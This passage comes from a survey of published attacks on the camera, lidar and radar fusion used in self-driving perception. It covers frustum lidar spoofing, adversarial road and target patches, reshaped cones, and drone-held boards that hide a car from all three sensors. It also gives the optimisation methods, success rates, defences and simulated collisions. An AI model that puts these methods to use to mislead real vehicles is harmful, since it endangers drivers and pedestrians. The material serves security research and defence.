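Still, the researchers found the best position for each car by trying every position and looking at the output, which an attacker can't do. They suspect that the same settings would work on many detectors, but they didn't test this separately. An attacker who doesn't know the best setting can partly make up for it by moving the points between frames, since a vehicle processes several frames a second.

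Hiding a real car was harder. With a suitable choice of distance, the attack could make every detector except EPNet miss about half of the cars 35 metres away. Adding points leaves the genuine ones in place, so the detector still has the evidence it needs. *You Can't See Me* (2022) instead uses laser signals to make a lidar lose the genuine points on an obstacle, and tests this on three camera-lidar fusion models. A cascaded detector then has little left to examine in the frustum, even if the camera detects the car perfectly.

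### From a single frame to a driving decision

A false car that appears for one frame may have no effect, because vehicles track objects over time and discard detections that don't fit a plausible movement. Hallyburton and colleagues therefore ran two sequences of frames through a Kalman filter, which predicts an object's path. The filter received detections from Frustum PointNet five times a second and rejected any that fell too far from the predicted path. The attacker could add at most 65 false lidar points.

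The first sequence imitates a large intersection, with a stationary car 35 metres away. The attacker injected ten clusters over two seconds, each placed so that the car seemed to accelerate towards the vehicle. The detector and the filter accepted eight of the ten, and the filter then predicted a collision in just over a second. In the second sequence, the vehicle follows another car on a motorway at 25 metres per second. Five clusters, moving gradually away from the vehicle over one second, made the car in front appear to speed away. An adaptive cruise control that relied on this track would accelerate towards a car that hadn't changed speed.

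These sequences are better evidence of danger than the 75 million separate frames because the attacker committed to a plan that the filter could have rejected. But they are only two chosen scenes, so they don't show how often such a plan would work.

The researchers also tested Baidu's Apollo, which runs separate camera and lidar detectors and combines their results during tracking, a form of late fusion. They recorded a drive in a simulator, added the false points to the recording in front of a real car, ran Apollo on the altered data, and replayed its commands in the simulator. Apollo braked hard and stopped in its lane. The camera detector detected the real car throughout, but its detection was compatible with a car at either the real or the false distance. Because the sensor data came from a recording, the test is informative only until the vehicle braked. The researchers had also planned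 to test points behind the car, but couldn't because Apollo could barely swerve, even when a real car was heading straight for it.

Only part of this attack was tested on real equipment. Hallyburton and colleagues aimed a laser at a real lidar past a car standing between them. They could place a stable cluster of false points behind the car and move it steadily nearer or farther, and this also worked when the car was moving. The pattern of false points assumed in the simulations is therefore physically possible, at least in this arrangement. But the lidar and the laser both stayed still. A dangerous attack would have to keep the laser on a small target on a moving vehicle, and the researchers state that nobody had fully demonstrated this. Equipment that automatically tracks and aims at a lidar has improved since then, but that doesn't by itself show that a fused system on a moving car would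 accept the false points for long enough to be dangerous.

### Which parts of an image a fused network depends on

Cheng and colleagues chose to attack the camera because printing a patch is much cheaper than building a laser system or manufacturing a specially shaped object. The camera is also less important than lidar in these models, whose lidar-only versions detect objects far better than their camera-only versions. If attacking the camera is enough to defeat them, lidar is not much of a safeguard.

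Their first attempt showed that a single method wouldn't work on every model. They put an ordinary adversarial patch on the road in a nuScenes scene and tested two feature-level models. One of them, BEVFusion-PKU, missed the objects near the patch. The other, DeepInteraction, detected everything as before. (BEVFusion-PKU shares its name with the BEVFusion of Liu and colleagues, which Cheng and colleagues call BEVFusion-MIT. Both join camera and lidar features in a bird's-eye-view grid.)

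To find out where each model is vulnerable, they developed a sensitivity map. A computer searches at the same time for an image pattern $p$ and a mask $M$, which has a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel. The altered image is

$$x' = x \odot (1 - M) + p \odot M$$

so a pixel keeps its original colour where $M$ is 0 and takes the attacker's colour where $M$ is 1. The search minimises

$$L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda L_{\text{mask}}$$

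The first term is small when the detector gives every object a score near zero, and the second is small when the mask is mostly near zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Since every altered pixel adds to the second term, the mask stays high only where altering pixels greatly lowers the detector's scores. The attack does not change the lidar data.

Cheng and colleagues call a model **object-sensitive** if its average mask value on objects is more than three times the average on the background, and **globally sensitive** otherwise. Four of the six fused models they tested were object-sensitive, and so was BEVFormer, a camera-only model included for comparison. The two BEVFusion models were globally sensitive, so changes to an empty stretch of road could affect what they detected elsewhere. Of the six fused models, only these two combine their features in a bird's-eye-view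 grid, which may explain the difference, but two models are too few to be sure.

### Patches on the road and on the target

The two types of model call for different attacks, both of them white-box. In a scene-oriented attack, the patch lies on the road or another fixed surface near a stopped vehicle, for example at an intersection. The attacker optimises it for that one place, but it has to work on any people and vehicles that pass through, including ones that were absent during optimisation. In an object-oriented attack, the attacker attaches the patch to the target, and it has to keep working as the background changes.

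Cheng and colleagues tested the patches digitally on 375 nuScenes frames, calculating how each patch would look from the camera's position. The table gives mAP for the road patch and, for the patch on the target, the target's average detection score.

| Model | mAP, no patch | mAP, road patch | Target score, no patch | Target score, patch on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 | 0.353 | 0.712 | 0.168 |
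| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.714 | 0.219 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.655 | 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.658 | 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 | 0.862 | 0.894 | 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.734 | 0.177 |
| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.519 | 0.514 | 0.955 | 0.095 |

As the sensitivity map had predicted, the road patch severely degraded detection in the two globally sensitive models and barely affected the others. Pedestrian detection was among the worst affected. Its average precision fell from 0.990 to 0.242 with BEVFusion-PKU and from 0.989 to 0.337 with BEVFusion-MIT, even though the attack did not alter the lidar data on each pedestrian.

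All six fused models were vulnerable to a patch on the target car. Their average score fell from 0.728 to 0.156, while detection of other objects in the scene hardly changed. A vehicle with a low enough cut-off would still detect the car at 0.156, but with very little margin.

When the patch was on the target, BEVFusion-MIT kept the highest target score, although it had done badly against the road patch, and TransFusion kept the lowest, although the road patch hadn't affected it at all. A developer who chose a model for its resistance to road patches could therefore end up with the one that is easiest to make miss a particular car.

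The comparison with BEVFormer, a camera-only model, is only weak evidence that fused models are more robust. BEVFormer's target score fell by 90%, compared with an average of 79% for the fused models, but TransFusion's fell by 89% and ended lower than BEVFormer's. The networks also differ in much more than their sensors, unlike the matched models in the digital comparisons of early and feature-level fusion. None of the six fused models is a late-fusion or cascaded system, so the results don't apply to a vehicle whose lidar detector can report an object by itself.

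### A patch in a real street

For their physical test, Cheng and colleagues photographed three pedestrians on a closed road, with the camera mounted on a tripod instead of a car to limit the risk to participants. The pedestrians' positions were similar to those in a nuScenes recording, and the new photographs replaced the front-camera images in 30 frames. The lidar data and the other camera views came from the original recording.

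The substitution could have confused the model by itself, so they also tested photographs without a patch. The pedestrians' average score was 0.673 with the original images and 0.672 with these photographs, so the substitution alone barely changed the average. With the patch in the scene, the average fell to 0.217, and each of the three pedestrians' scores fell by between 65% and 72%.

A printed pattern can therefore mislead a fused model even with real lighting, printing errors and a real lens. However, the sample is small and the camera didn't move, whereas a camera on a driving vehicle would record the patch from constantly changing distances.

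### Why another study found camera attacks harmless

*What Would Trojans Do?* (Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested the effects of a Trojan, a malicious modification hidden inside a sensor that can alter its data once triggered. The attacker controls either the camera or the lidar but has no access to the rest of the vehicle. Attacks on the lidar could cause emergency braking or collisions, because the fusion system depended heavily on the lidar's three-dimensional data. For the same reason, attacks on the camera alone had minimal effects on safety.

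The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies assume different attackers. An attacker inside the camera has far more control over the image than someone with a printed patch, but the Trojan's designer doesn't know the detection software, the vehicle's surroundings or even where the sensor is mounted. The Trojan must also alter data in real time, without running a long optimisation. Cheng and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the network fully and could spend thousands of steps refining a pattern. Their result shows how much harm the image can do in the worst case, while the Trojan study is closer to what an attacker with little knowledge could expect.

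The two studies also measured attacks at different stages. Cheng and colleagues mainly measured detection scores in individual frames, while in the Trojan study an attack had to pass through tracking and change how the vehicle behaved. Some patches that lower a detection score might not change the vehicle's behaviour. A Trojan carrying a pattern optimised in advance might do much better, though its designer would first have to find out which network the vehicle runs.

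Attackers need less knowledge of the network to attack through the lidar than through the camera. The frustum attack and the Trojan attacks both worked without this knowledge because they exploit the fact that nearly all of these systems rely on lidar to measure how far away an object is. However, lidar attacks require better access or equipment than camera attacks.

### Stereo cameras as a remedy for the frustum attack

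Duke University's *WARNING*, a press release on the frustum attack, lists 3D cameras and data from nearby vehicles as possible remedies. 3D cameras measure distance, which could help if the attack works because ordinary cameras can't.

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side. Software finds the same detail in both images and measures its disparity $d$, the number of pixels by which it has shifted. With focal length $f$ in pixels and a gap of $B$ metres between the lenses, the distance is

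$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

Suppose $f$ is 700 pixels and $B$ is half a metre. A disparity of 35 pixels then puts an object 10 metres away. False lidar points 7 metres behind a real car would now conflict with the image as well as with the genuine lidar points. The check gets weaker with distance, because an error of $\Delta d$ in the disparity shifts the estimate by about $Z^2\Delta d/(fB)$. A half-pixel error shifts it by 14 centimetres at 10 metres, 1.8 metres at 35 metres and 5 metres at 60 metres. The frustum attack created false cars most reliably at 15 to 60 metres, so stereo would help least at the far end of that range.

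Attackers can also falsify the stereo measurement. *DepthVanish* (2025) sets out why repeating patterns are difficult for stereo software. If a pattern repeats every $s$ pixels, the cost of matching pixel $x$ at disparity $d$ is nearly the same as at any whole number of repeats away:

$$C(x, d) \approx C(x, d + ns)$$

If the pattern in the example above repeats every 7 pixels, disparities of 28, 35 and 42 pixels fit the images about equally well, giving distances of 12.5, 10 and 8.3 metres. But this ambiguity doesn't always produce a wrong answer. When the researchers put a simple repeating pattern on a patch 7 metres away, the software still estimated 7.1 metres.

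Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, got much stronger results from simple repeating patterns. They trace the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and are calibrated. With one popular commercial stereo camera, they made an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than it was. In a real driving setting, a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving system. In simulations, the attack was feasible at speeds up to 40 kilometres per hour.

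The tests include SGM-DDC, a model that fuses stereo images with lidar, as well as conventional stereo software and neural networks. But the displacements of 20 and 12 metres are for a stereo camera alone, so they don't show how much lidar data would limit the error. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) mentions using lidar to correct a stereo camera under attack but doesn't test it.

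Stereo cameras would still make the original frustum attack harder. An attacker would have to keep the false lidar points within the stereo camera's margin of error, or also attack the stereo camera and make the two false distances match. But stereo depth can be attacked too, so designers can't assume that the second distance measurement is safe.

### Newer detectors and newer attacks

The seven detectors in the large frustum simulation all date from 2020 or earlier, and the recordings came from KITTI, which has a single forward view. None of the fused detectors combines camera and lidar features in a bird's-eye-view grid. The results of the 75 million attacks therefore describe an earlier generation of software, though the geometry behind the attacks hasn't changed.

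The frustum attack may work on grid-based models such as BEVFusion-MIT. This model spreads copies of each camera feature along the line of sight, so some of a real car's features land in the same cells as false lidar points in front of or behind it. But if the network estimates distance well from the image, the copies near the false points will be faint, and the attack may fail. Only a direct test could show which effect is stronger.

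Camera attacks have been tested more thoroughly on recent models, because Cheng and colleagues tested designs from 2021 to 2023. Their results partly agree with a traffic-cone experiment that Cui and colleagues published in November 2026. When only the camera data was altered, DeepInteraction's score fell by about 91%, compared with 83% for a patch on the target in the earlier study. BEVFusion's score fell by only 16%, compared with 69% for BEVFusion-MIT. Cui and colleagues designed their cone to affect both sensors, while Cheng and colleagues attacked only the image, which may explain some of the gap. Both experiments show that DeepInteraction depends on the camera, so this finding is unlikely to result from the method used in either one.

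Shahriar and colleagues found that delaying lidar data harmed detection far more than delaying images. But *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey that covers the same attack, reports that delaying the camera by three frames cut a standard measure of tracking accuracy by 73%. A system can therefore pass a single-frame detection test with one sensor compromised and still lose track of the objects it has detected.

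Some of the newest physical attacks have been tried on one sensor at a time. *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors*, by Marco Calipari and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, won the best-paper award at the vehicle-security conference VehicleSec in August 2026. The attack bends the light reaching a camera or lidar so that the sensor records the wrong part of its surroundings. The abstract in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026) describes trials in a laboratory and on a real research vehicle. A 20-degree shift seriously disrupted lidar-based estimates of the vehicle's movement and camera-based lane detection, and could send the vehicle into the opposite lane. Object detectors' confidence scores stayed almost the same, but the detectors put objects in the wrong places.

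The abstract reports no test of a fused detector, so the award-winning result isn't evidence that fusion fails. Geometry suggests that fusion could help if the attacker altered only one sensor. At 30 metres, a 20-degree shift moves an object about 10 metres sideways, so the camera and the lidar would disagree about the direction of nearly everything in view. The frustum attack avoids this disagreement because it falsifies only the distance.

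## Experiments in which several sensors are fooled together

When an attacker fools only the camera or only the lidar, the other sensor's detector can still give a correct result. If every detector fails, the fusion software has no correct result to use. Researchers have mostly tried to fool several sensors at once with physical objects. An attacker could also send each sensor a separate signal, coordinated so that all of them imitate the same false object.

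### Why one shape can affect two sensors

An attacker can alter both lidar and camera data with a single change to an object's shape. Suppose they push part of a traffic cone's surface inwards by 2 centimetres. A laser pulse that hits the dent returns slightly later, so the lidar records that point 2 centimetres farther away. In the camera image, the dent looks lighter or darker because it faces the sun at a different angle, and from some directions it changes the cone's outline.

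Comparing the sensors doesn't reveal this kind of attack. If both detectors miss the cone, they agree that the road is empty.

Although the change reaches both sensors, the dents that mislead a camera network might differ from those that mislead a lidar network, and there might be no single shape that misleads both. Cao, Wang and colleagues tested whether one shape could mislead both the camera and lidar detectors in two open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware.

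### Computing a cone that both detectors miss

Cao and colleagues began with a mesh, a computer model whose surface consists of small triangles. Their program could move the corners of the triangles, called vertices. They didn't let it change the object's colours, because strange colours would make the object conspicuous.

The program inserts each candidate shape into camera and lidar data recorded on a real road. It calculates where the lidar's beams would hit the object and draws the same object into the camera image, allowing for the different positions of the two sensors. Both calculations are differentiable, so the program can work out how moving any vertex slightly would change a detector's confidence score. It can then move each vertex in the direction that lowers the score.

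Lidar detectors interrupt this process. Many sort the points into grid cells and give the network only summaries, such as the number of points in each cell. A small movement usually leaves a point in the same cell, so the count stays the same. When the point crosses into another cell, the count jumps. Neither result indicates which way the program should move the vertex.

Cao and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no question of whether a point is in a cell with a smooth approximation. For a cell with length $L$, width $W$ and height $H$, a simple version is

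$$\left(1-\frac{d_u}{L}\right)\left(1-\frac{d_v}{W}\right)\left(1-\frac{d_w}{H}\right)$$

where $d_u$, $d_v$ and $d_w$ are the distances from the point to the cell's centre along the three axes. If the cell is a cube with sides of length 1 and the distances are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, the result is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.504. The right answer is 1, because the point is inside the cell. Cao and colleagues therefore replaced each distance with an S-shaped curve that stays close to zero inside the cell and rises steeply at its boundary, which brings the result to almost exactly 1. The attack was more sensitive to the steepness of this curve than to any other setting.

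The program then searches for one shape that lowers both detectors' scores. In simplified form, it solves

$$\min_{S'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\,c_C(t(S')) + c_L(t(S')) + \lambda R(S')\,\big] \quad \text{subject to } \|S'-S\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $S$ is the ordinary object, $S'$ is the altered one, and $c_C$ and $c_L$ are the confidence scores that the camera and lidar detectors give it. The term $R$, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises rough surfaces, which are hard to manufacture and look suspicious. Each vertex can move at most $\epsilon$ along each axis, and $\epsilon$ was 2 centimetres in the main tests.

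$\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over random positions and rotations $t$. The distance to the object changes as the vehicle approaches, so an attacker has little use for a shape that works from only one position. For positions 5 to 35 metres ahead, averaging raised the success rate from about 80% to over 95%.

### Results in recorded scenes and in simulation

Cao and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if both detectors missed the object. Their experiment therefore tests late fusion under any rule for combining the detectors' outputs. Even a system that needs only one detector to report an object would miss this one, and so would any stricter system.

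The researchers tested each object in 100 KITTI scenes in which the detectors always found the ordinary version of the object. The object stood 7 metres ahead of the vehicle, roughly the braking distance at 40 kilometres per hour. The researchers combined two generations of Apollo's lidar detector with two camera detectors.

| Object | Pairs of detectors tested | Both detectors missed it |
|---|---|---|
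| Traffic cone | 2 | 100% with each pair |
| Bench | 2 | 100% with each pair |
| Toy car | 4 | 91%, 93%, 96% and 97% |

Random dents of about the same average size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes. A genetic algorithm, which tries many variants without calculating the best direction, reached 9% after testing twice as many shapes. The high success rates therefore come from the optimisation, not just from the cone's being misshapen. Still, 8% is high given that both detectors had found the original cone every time, and it suggests that ordinary wear could occasionally hide a cone.

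The attacker in these tests had full knowledge of the detectors and had recordings of the target road. Toy cars designed to fool one pair of detectors fooled the other pairs about 75% of the time on average. But the four pairs were made from only two lidar detectors and two camera detectors, so in many of these cases the new pair shared one detector with the original.

In a simulator, a vehicle running Apollo and travelling at 30 kilometres per hour hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for an ordinary cone in all 100 runs. Neither detector found the altered cone in any frame. The runs repeated a single scenario with small differences in timing and path, so they show that the attack was reliable in that scenario but not that it would be as reliable on other roads.

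The lidar recorded points on the cone throughout, but the system failed to recognise the object. A system that braked for any solid cluster of points in its lane, whether or not a network could classify it, might have stopped, although it would probably also brake for harmless things.

### Hiding a car with an object on its roof

Apollo and Autoware combine finished detections. Cao and colleagues left the study of networks that combine features to later work. Other researchers attacked such networks by placing an object on a car's roof to make the detector miss the car. They optimised the object's shape and colours, and looked for one object that would work on any car in the dataset.

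Tu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, attacked MMF, a feature-level detector that attaches image features to locations in space. They used KITTI and a larger private dataset called XENITH, with about 78,000 labelled vehicles. To learn which sensor mattered more, they optimised some objects against only one branch of the network. These objects still appeared in both sensors' data, as real ones would. The table gives the share of previously detected cars that the detector then missed.

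| Detector | Object optimised against | KITTI | XENITH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar only | lidar | 31.9% | 23.8% |
| Camera and lidar | neither (random shape and colours) | 5.7% | 5.1% |
| Camera and lidar | lidar branch | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| Camera and lidar | camera branch | 26.1% | 42.8% |
| Camera and lidar | both branches | 32.8% | 43.2% |

Adding the camera protected the detector well against an object designed to fool lidar. But when the attacker could also choose the object's colours, the fused detector did no better than the lidar-only one on KITTI and much worse on XENITH. On XENITH, nearly all the damage came through the camera branch, and optimising against lidar as well added less than half a percentage point. The fused and lidar-only detectors may differ in more than the camera, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Even so, the result is evidence against assuming that a fused model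 is always more robust than a single-sensor one, since an extra sensor also gives the attacker another input to corrupt.

The object could also make the detector report cars that weren't there, sometimes far behind the real one. This happened in 11.8% of trials on XENITH, compared with 4.2% for a random object. Tu and colleagues trace the distant errors to how the network matches pixels to lidar points. Two things far apart in space can be only a few pixels apart in the image, so a small mismatch can attach the object's corrupted features to a distant lidar point. Mismatches arise because each image feature draws on surrounding pixels, and because a rotating lidar records its points gradually while a camera takes its picture almost instantly.

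### Cascaded and feature-level models compared

Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Universal Physical Attacks on Cascaded Camera-LiDAR 3D Object Detection Models*, attacked Frustum PointNet, the cascaded detector that also features in the frustum attack. With the optimised object on every car, average precision for clearly visible cars fell from 85.7 to 27.5 on a 100-point scale. Altering only the lidar data reduced it to 37.4, and altering only the image reduced it to 51.9. For partly hidden cars, altering only the image was slightly more effective, with a score of 36.0 compared with 37.8 for lidar.

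From these figures alone, Frustum PointNet appears about as vulnerable through lidar as through the camera. The same team's follow-up, *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection* (2021), also tests a plain grey sphere with no optimisation as a control, and the result changes this interpretation. The follow-up also compares Frustum PointNet with the feature-level detector EPNet. The average-precision columns cover clearly visible cars.

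| Object on the roof | Cars missed, cascaded | Cars missed, feature-level | Average precision, cascaded | Average precision, feature-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 91.2 | 95.9 |
| Plain grey sphere | 24.4% | 5.5% | 52.8 | 94.7 |
| Optimised against lidar | 34.2% | 5.9% | 37.4 | 93.9 |
| Optimised against the camera | 42.8% | 48.6% | 50.7 | 38.0 |
| Optimised against both | 55.6% | 63.2% | 29.0 | 22.1 |

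An ordinary sphere made the cascaded model stop detecting a quarter of the cars. Optimising the sphere's shape against lidar raised that share by only about 10 percentage points. Abdelfattah and colleagues think this happens because a cascaded model trains on narrow regions that contain little besides the car, so it never learns what a car with something on its roof looks like. This is a serious weakness, but a roof box or a pair of skis might trigger it without any attacker.

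Many of the "missed" cars may also have been detected, but in the wrong place. The researchers counted a car as detected only if the area shared by the reported and true boxes was more than 70% of the total area the two boxes covered. Frustum PointNet, which always assumes that its frustum contains a car, still found a high share of cars when the researchers relaxed this overlap requirement. Placing a car half a metre from its true position is less dangerous than reporting an empty road.

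Changing the object's shape barely affected EPNet, but changing the object's colours hid nearly half the cars. EPNet tends to report cars that don't exist, which earlier made it the fused detector most easily fooled by naive lidar spoofing. The same tendency may protect it against changes in shape. EPNet proposes many boxes for each car, and a shape that hides the car from lidar has to suppress all of them.

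The results don't establish that the cascaded design is safer overall, even though its combined figure is lower (55.6% against 63.2%). The object could be up to 120 centimetres long and wide in the attack on EPNet, but only 80 in the attack on Frustum PointNet. In the single-sensor tests, the researchers inserted the object into only one sensor's data for Frustum PointNet, while for EPNet it appeared in both. The two papers report identical lidar-only precision scores for Frustum PointNet but different scores without an attack, so even comparisons within a column need some caution.

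The camera mattered most against both feature-level models, MMF and EPNet, whereas shape alone fooled the lidar detector in the cone experiment. These results are compatible because Cao and colleagues changed the whole object that the lidar was supposed to detect, while an object on a car's roof leaves the lidar points on the car's body intact. The lidar branch therefore still receives good evidence of a car.

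### Attempts to harden the networks

Tu and colleagues trained MMF against objects of the same kind and added layers that filter noise out of the image features. The share of cars that their object hid on XENITH fell from 43.2% to 3.6%, and average precision on unaltered data fell by less than one point. False detections fell only from 11.8% to 7.5%, which fits the explanation that they come partly from mismatched pixels and points. The researchers warn that this training may not protect against other kinds of attack.

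Cao and colleagues' defences worked less well. Smoothing the inputs cut their altered cone's success rate from 100% to 66% without making the ordinary cone harder to detect. After they retrained one camera detector on altered benches, the attack still worked 69% of the time. They couldn't retrain Apollo's detectors because Baidu hadn't released the training data, so the lidar half of the system didn't have this protection.

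### Radar as a third sensor

None of these objects targets radar. In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) tested an existing rooftop attack on a late-fusion system with all three kinds of sensor. They used 100 KITTI scenes and simulated the radar signals, because KITTI has no radar data. With the object in place, the camera detector found 1% of the target cars and the lidar detector 51%, but the radar found every one. The system accepted a detection from any one sensor, so the attack never succeeded. This is one of the clearest results in favour of adding a sensor based on different physics.

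The same researchers then designed an attack that includes radar. A radar reports an object when the energy of its echo exceeds a threshold, which the software sets according to the background noise. If the threshold were very low, the vehicle would keep braking for echoes from trees and lamp posts. The attacker therefore only has to weaken the echo until it falls below the threshold. A smooth reflecting surface reflects radar waves much as a mirror reflects light, so a tilted surface in front of a car can deflect part of the beam away from the radar.

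Zhu and colleagues combined this effect with a colour pattern optimised to fool the camera. They used small flat boards, which also add points to the lidar data and block some of the real ones. A program first searched for good positions, because position affected the lidar detector more than shape did. It then adjusted the colours and angles and removed unnecessary parts.

In the 100 KITTI scenes, the boards cut detection to 2% for lidar, 3% for the camera and 1% for radar. All three sensors missed the car in 94% of cases. With randomly placed boards, only 1% of attacks succeeded. Radar had stopped the attack that used a rooftop object because the object didn't affect radar, not because radar is inherently hard to fool.

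### Tests with real sensors

All the success rates so far come from objects inserted into recordings or simulations. Real sensors add noise, and a manufactured object never matches its computer model exactly.

Cao and colleagues carried out two physical tests, neither of which fully tested the cone. Early in the project, when they had a vehicle with a lidar, they drove it around a 75-centimetre cube with an optimised shape. The then-current version of Apollo's lidar detector found this cube in 1 of 108 frames, and a plain cube of the same size in 84 of 99. The difference is large, but frames from one drive are similar to each other and shouldn't count as separate trials. The test also didn't involve the camera.

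The researchers later lost access to the vehicle, so they tested the altered cone on both sensors in a model street at a scale of 1 to 6.67. The detectors found an ordinary cone at 19 of 20 positions, while both missed the altered cone at 18 of 20. With the older lidar detector, which they hadn't designed the cone to fool, both detectors missed the altered cone at 17 positions, but they also missed the ordinary cone at 4.

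At full size, the 20 positions would all fit within a square about 40 centimetres across, and the cone would be 3 to 3.5 metres from the sensors, much less than the distance a car needs to brake from 40 kilometres per hour. The test is good evidence that a manufactured shape can fool a real camera and a real lidar at close range, but it doesn't show that both would keep missing a full-size cone as a vehicle approached.

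Zhu and colleagues came closer to such a test. They fitted a Lincoln saloon with one lidar, one camera and one radar, and drove it towards another car, starting 30 metres away and ending 5 metres away. In two scenes, a pair of drones held the boards in position. In a further test, the boards were on the target car, disguised as advertising. The table shows the share of frames in which each sensor's detector found the car.

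| Condition | Frames | Lidar | Camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boards, before the drone tests | 343 | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Boards on drones | 351 | 4% | 7% | 0% |
| No boards, before the advertising test | 161 | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Boards on the car | 138 | 6% | 1% | 0% |

With the drones, at least one detector found the car in 10% of frames, so the attack succeeded in 90%. That share was zero beyond 15 metres, 5% between 15 and 10 metres, and 24% between 10 and 5 metres. These late, scattered detections might not help, since tracking software often ignores an object until it has appeared several times in a short period.

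The attack still worked about 90% of the time when the boards were 15 centimetres out of place or 12 degrees off their intended angle. A passing vehicle, an approach from slightly to one side, and changes in the car's speed between 8 and 32 kilometres per hour all made little difference.

Zhu and colleagues fed the detections into Apollo's planning software to see what a vehicle would do. Without the boards, the planned path stopped 8 metres short of the target, but with them it led to a collision in both scenes. Apollo did not control a real vehicle, so this part of the evidence is a simulation based on real sensor data.

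These are the strongest physical results for an attack on several sensors, because all three sensors operated on a moving vehicle and the fusion rule was the one that makes hiding an object hardest. They also show that camera, lidar and radar can be fooled together outside a laboratory. But the attacker knew the detectors in full and chose the scenes. The test vehicle had one sensor of each kind, while a Waymo vehicle has 40 sensors in total. Boards placed to deflect one radar's beam might not deflect another's, and sensors mounted farther apart would view the car from angles that the boards don't cover. Both effects should make the attack harder, but this experiment didn't measure by how much.

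### Objects that stay in view over time

Many recent detectors combine the current frame with earlier ones. An attack that works in one frame might fail against them, because the earlier frames still contain evidence of the object. Cui and colleagues designed their attack, AdvMTO, to account for this. Their altered traffic cone stays at a fixed place in the world while the recorded vehicle approaches, and their program recalculates how the cone would appear to the sensors in each earlier frame.

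Cui and colleagues tested two camera-lidar detectors, BEVFusion and DeepInteraction, and the camera-only BEVFormer. All three use a bird's-eye-view grid. An attack succeeded if it lowered the cone's confidence score from at least 0.3 to below 0.3. They also adapted the method of Cao and colleagues to the same detectors, which provides a rare comparison of two attacks under the same conditions.

| Detector | AdvMTO, colour | AdvMTO, shape | AdvMTO, both | Adapted method of Cao and colleagues, shape |
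|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInteraction | 100% | 33.8% | 100% | 72.5% |
| BEVFusion | 22.9% | 60.2% | 80.7% | 3.0% |
| BEVFormer | 85.5% | – | – | 41.9% |

The adapted method almost completely failed against BEVFusion, although it had a 100% success rate with cones in the original study. Cao and colleagues designed their objects for particular roads and attacked pairs of separate detectors, while Cui and colleagues needed one shape for every scene and attacked networks that combine features. Because of these differences, the result isn't a failed replication, but the original figure is a poor guide to how the method would perform against another system.

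BEVFormer keeps a memory of earlier frames. It failed to detect the altered cone 71.3% of the time when those frames contained an ordinary cone, and 85.6% of the time when the altered cone had been there throughout. Memory therefore gives some protection against an object that changes suddenly, but less against one that was altered from the start.

BEVFusion's results also depend on how researchers insert the object into past lidar data. When the cone appeared correctly in every lidar sweep, BEVFusion gave an ordinary cone a score of 0.443 and the altered cone 0.180. When the cone appeared only in the current sweep, the scores were 0.327 and 0.191. Leaving the object out of past sweeps therefore understates how much the attack lowers the score, because it makes even an ordinary cone hard to detect. Copying the current points into past sweeps reduced the attack's success rate from 82.3% to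 58.6%.

Distance reduces the danger in some cases. BEVFormer gave a version of the cone optimised from several angles an average detection score of 0.068 at 6.5 metres. At 10 metres the average was 0.596, and the detector would normally report the cone. BEVFusion scored it lower at the longer distance, with 0.347 at 5 metres and 0.167 at 10. DeepInteraction's score stayed at about 0.05 or below from 5 to 10 metres.

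These experiments were all digital, and even the ordinary cone was hard to detect. Cui and colleagues tried 450 placements in their test scenes and kept only the 181 in which all three detectors gave the ordinary cone a score of at least 0.3. They left tests with a manufactured cone and real sensors to future work.

### Coordinated signals that create a false object

Creating a false object is a different problem from hiding a real one. The frustum attack adds only lidar points, so it needs a real car in the camera image. On an empty road, the attacker would also have to falsify the image and make both false signals appear at the same place and time.

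In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) examine what would happen if an attacker fooled the camera and lidar together. They imagine one device that projects a pattern for the camera and another that injects false points into the lidar. If a false point is at position $(X, Y, Z)$, the pattern has to land on the pixels where a real object at that position would appear, so the attacker needs a good estimate of the sensors' relative position and orientation. Both signals also have to arrive within the same processing cycle, typically within tens of milliseconds, and keep matching as the vehicle moves.

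Khan and Hasan edited KITTI recordings rather than building or simulating these devices. They pasted in the image of a car or pedestrian, with a matching cluster of lidar points, 20 to 40 metres ahead. They ran a detection system based on PointPillars, a network that finds objects in lidar points, on the edited scenes. The system detected the false object in 342 of 400 scenes (85.5%). The rate was 88% for cars and 83% for pedestrians, with average confidence scores of 0.75 and 0.56.

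This figure is closer to the chance that the detector recognises a realistic object once both sensors have recorded one than to the chance that a roadside attacker would succeed. A better detector would probably score higher, because a detector is supposed to find a car that appears clearly in both inputs. The experiment assumes that the attacker has already produced those inputs, which is the physically difficult part.

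The 85.5% figure also doesn't measure how much the camera half of the attack contributed. PointPillars was designed for lidar data and might report a car from a realistic cluster of points alone. Measuring how much coordination helps would require testing the same scenes with only the lidar points added, and again with only the image altered.

The concern is still sound because, as in the impossibility proofs for compromised sensors, no fusion algorithm could reject a false pedestrian if every sensor recorded exactly what a real one would produce. Real attacks will leave some imperfections, such as a pattern that fades in sunlight or points that lag behind the vehicle's movement. A vehicle's ability to detect them depends on how precisely an attacker can match the signals on a moving target, which an experiment on pasted data can't measure.

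## Benchmarks of degraded, failed and missing sensors

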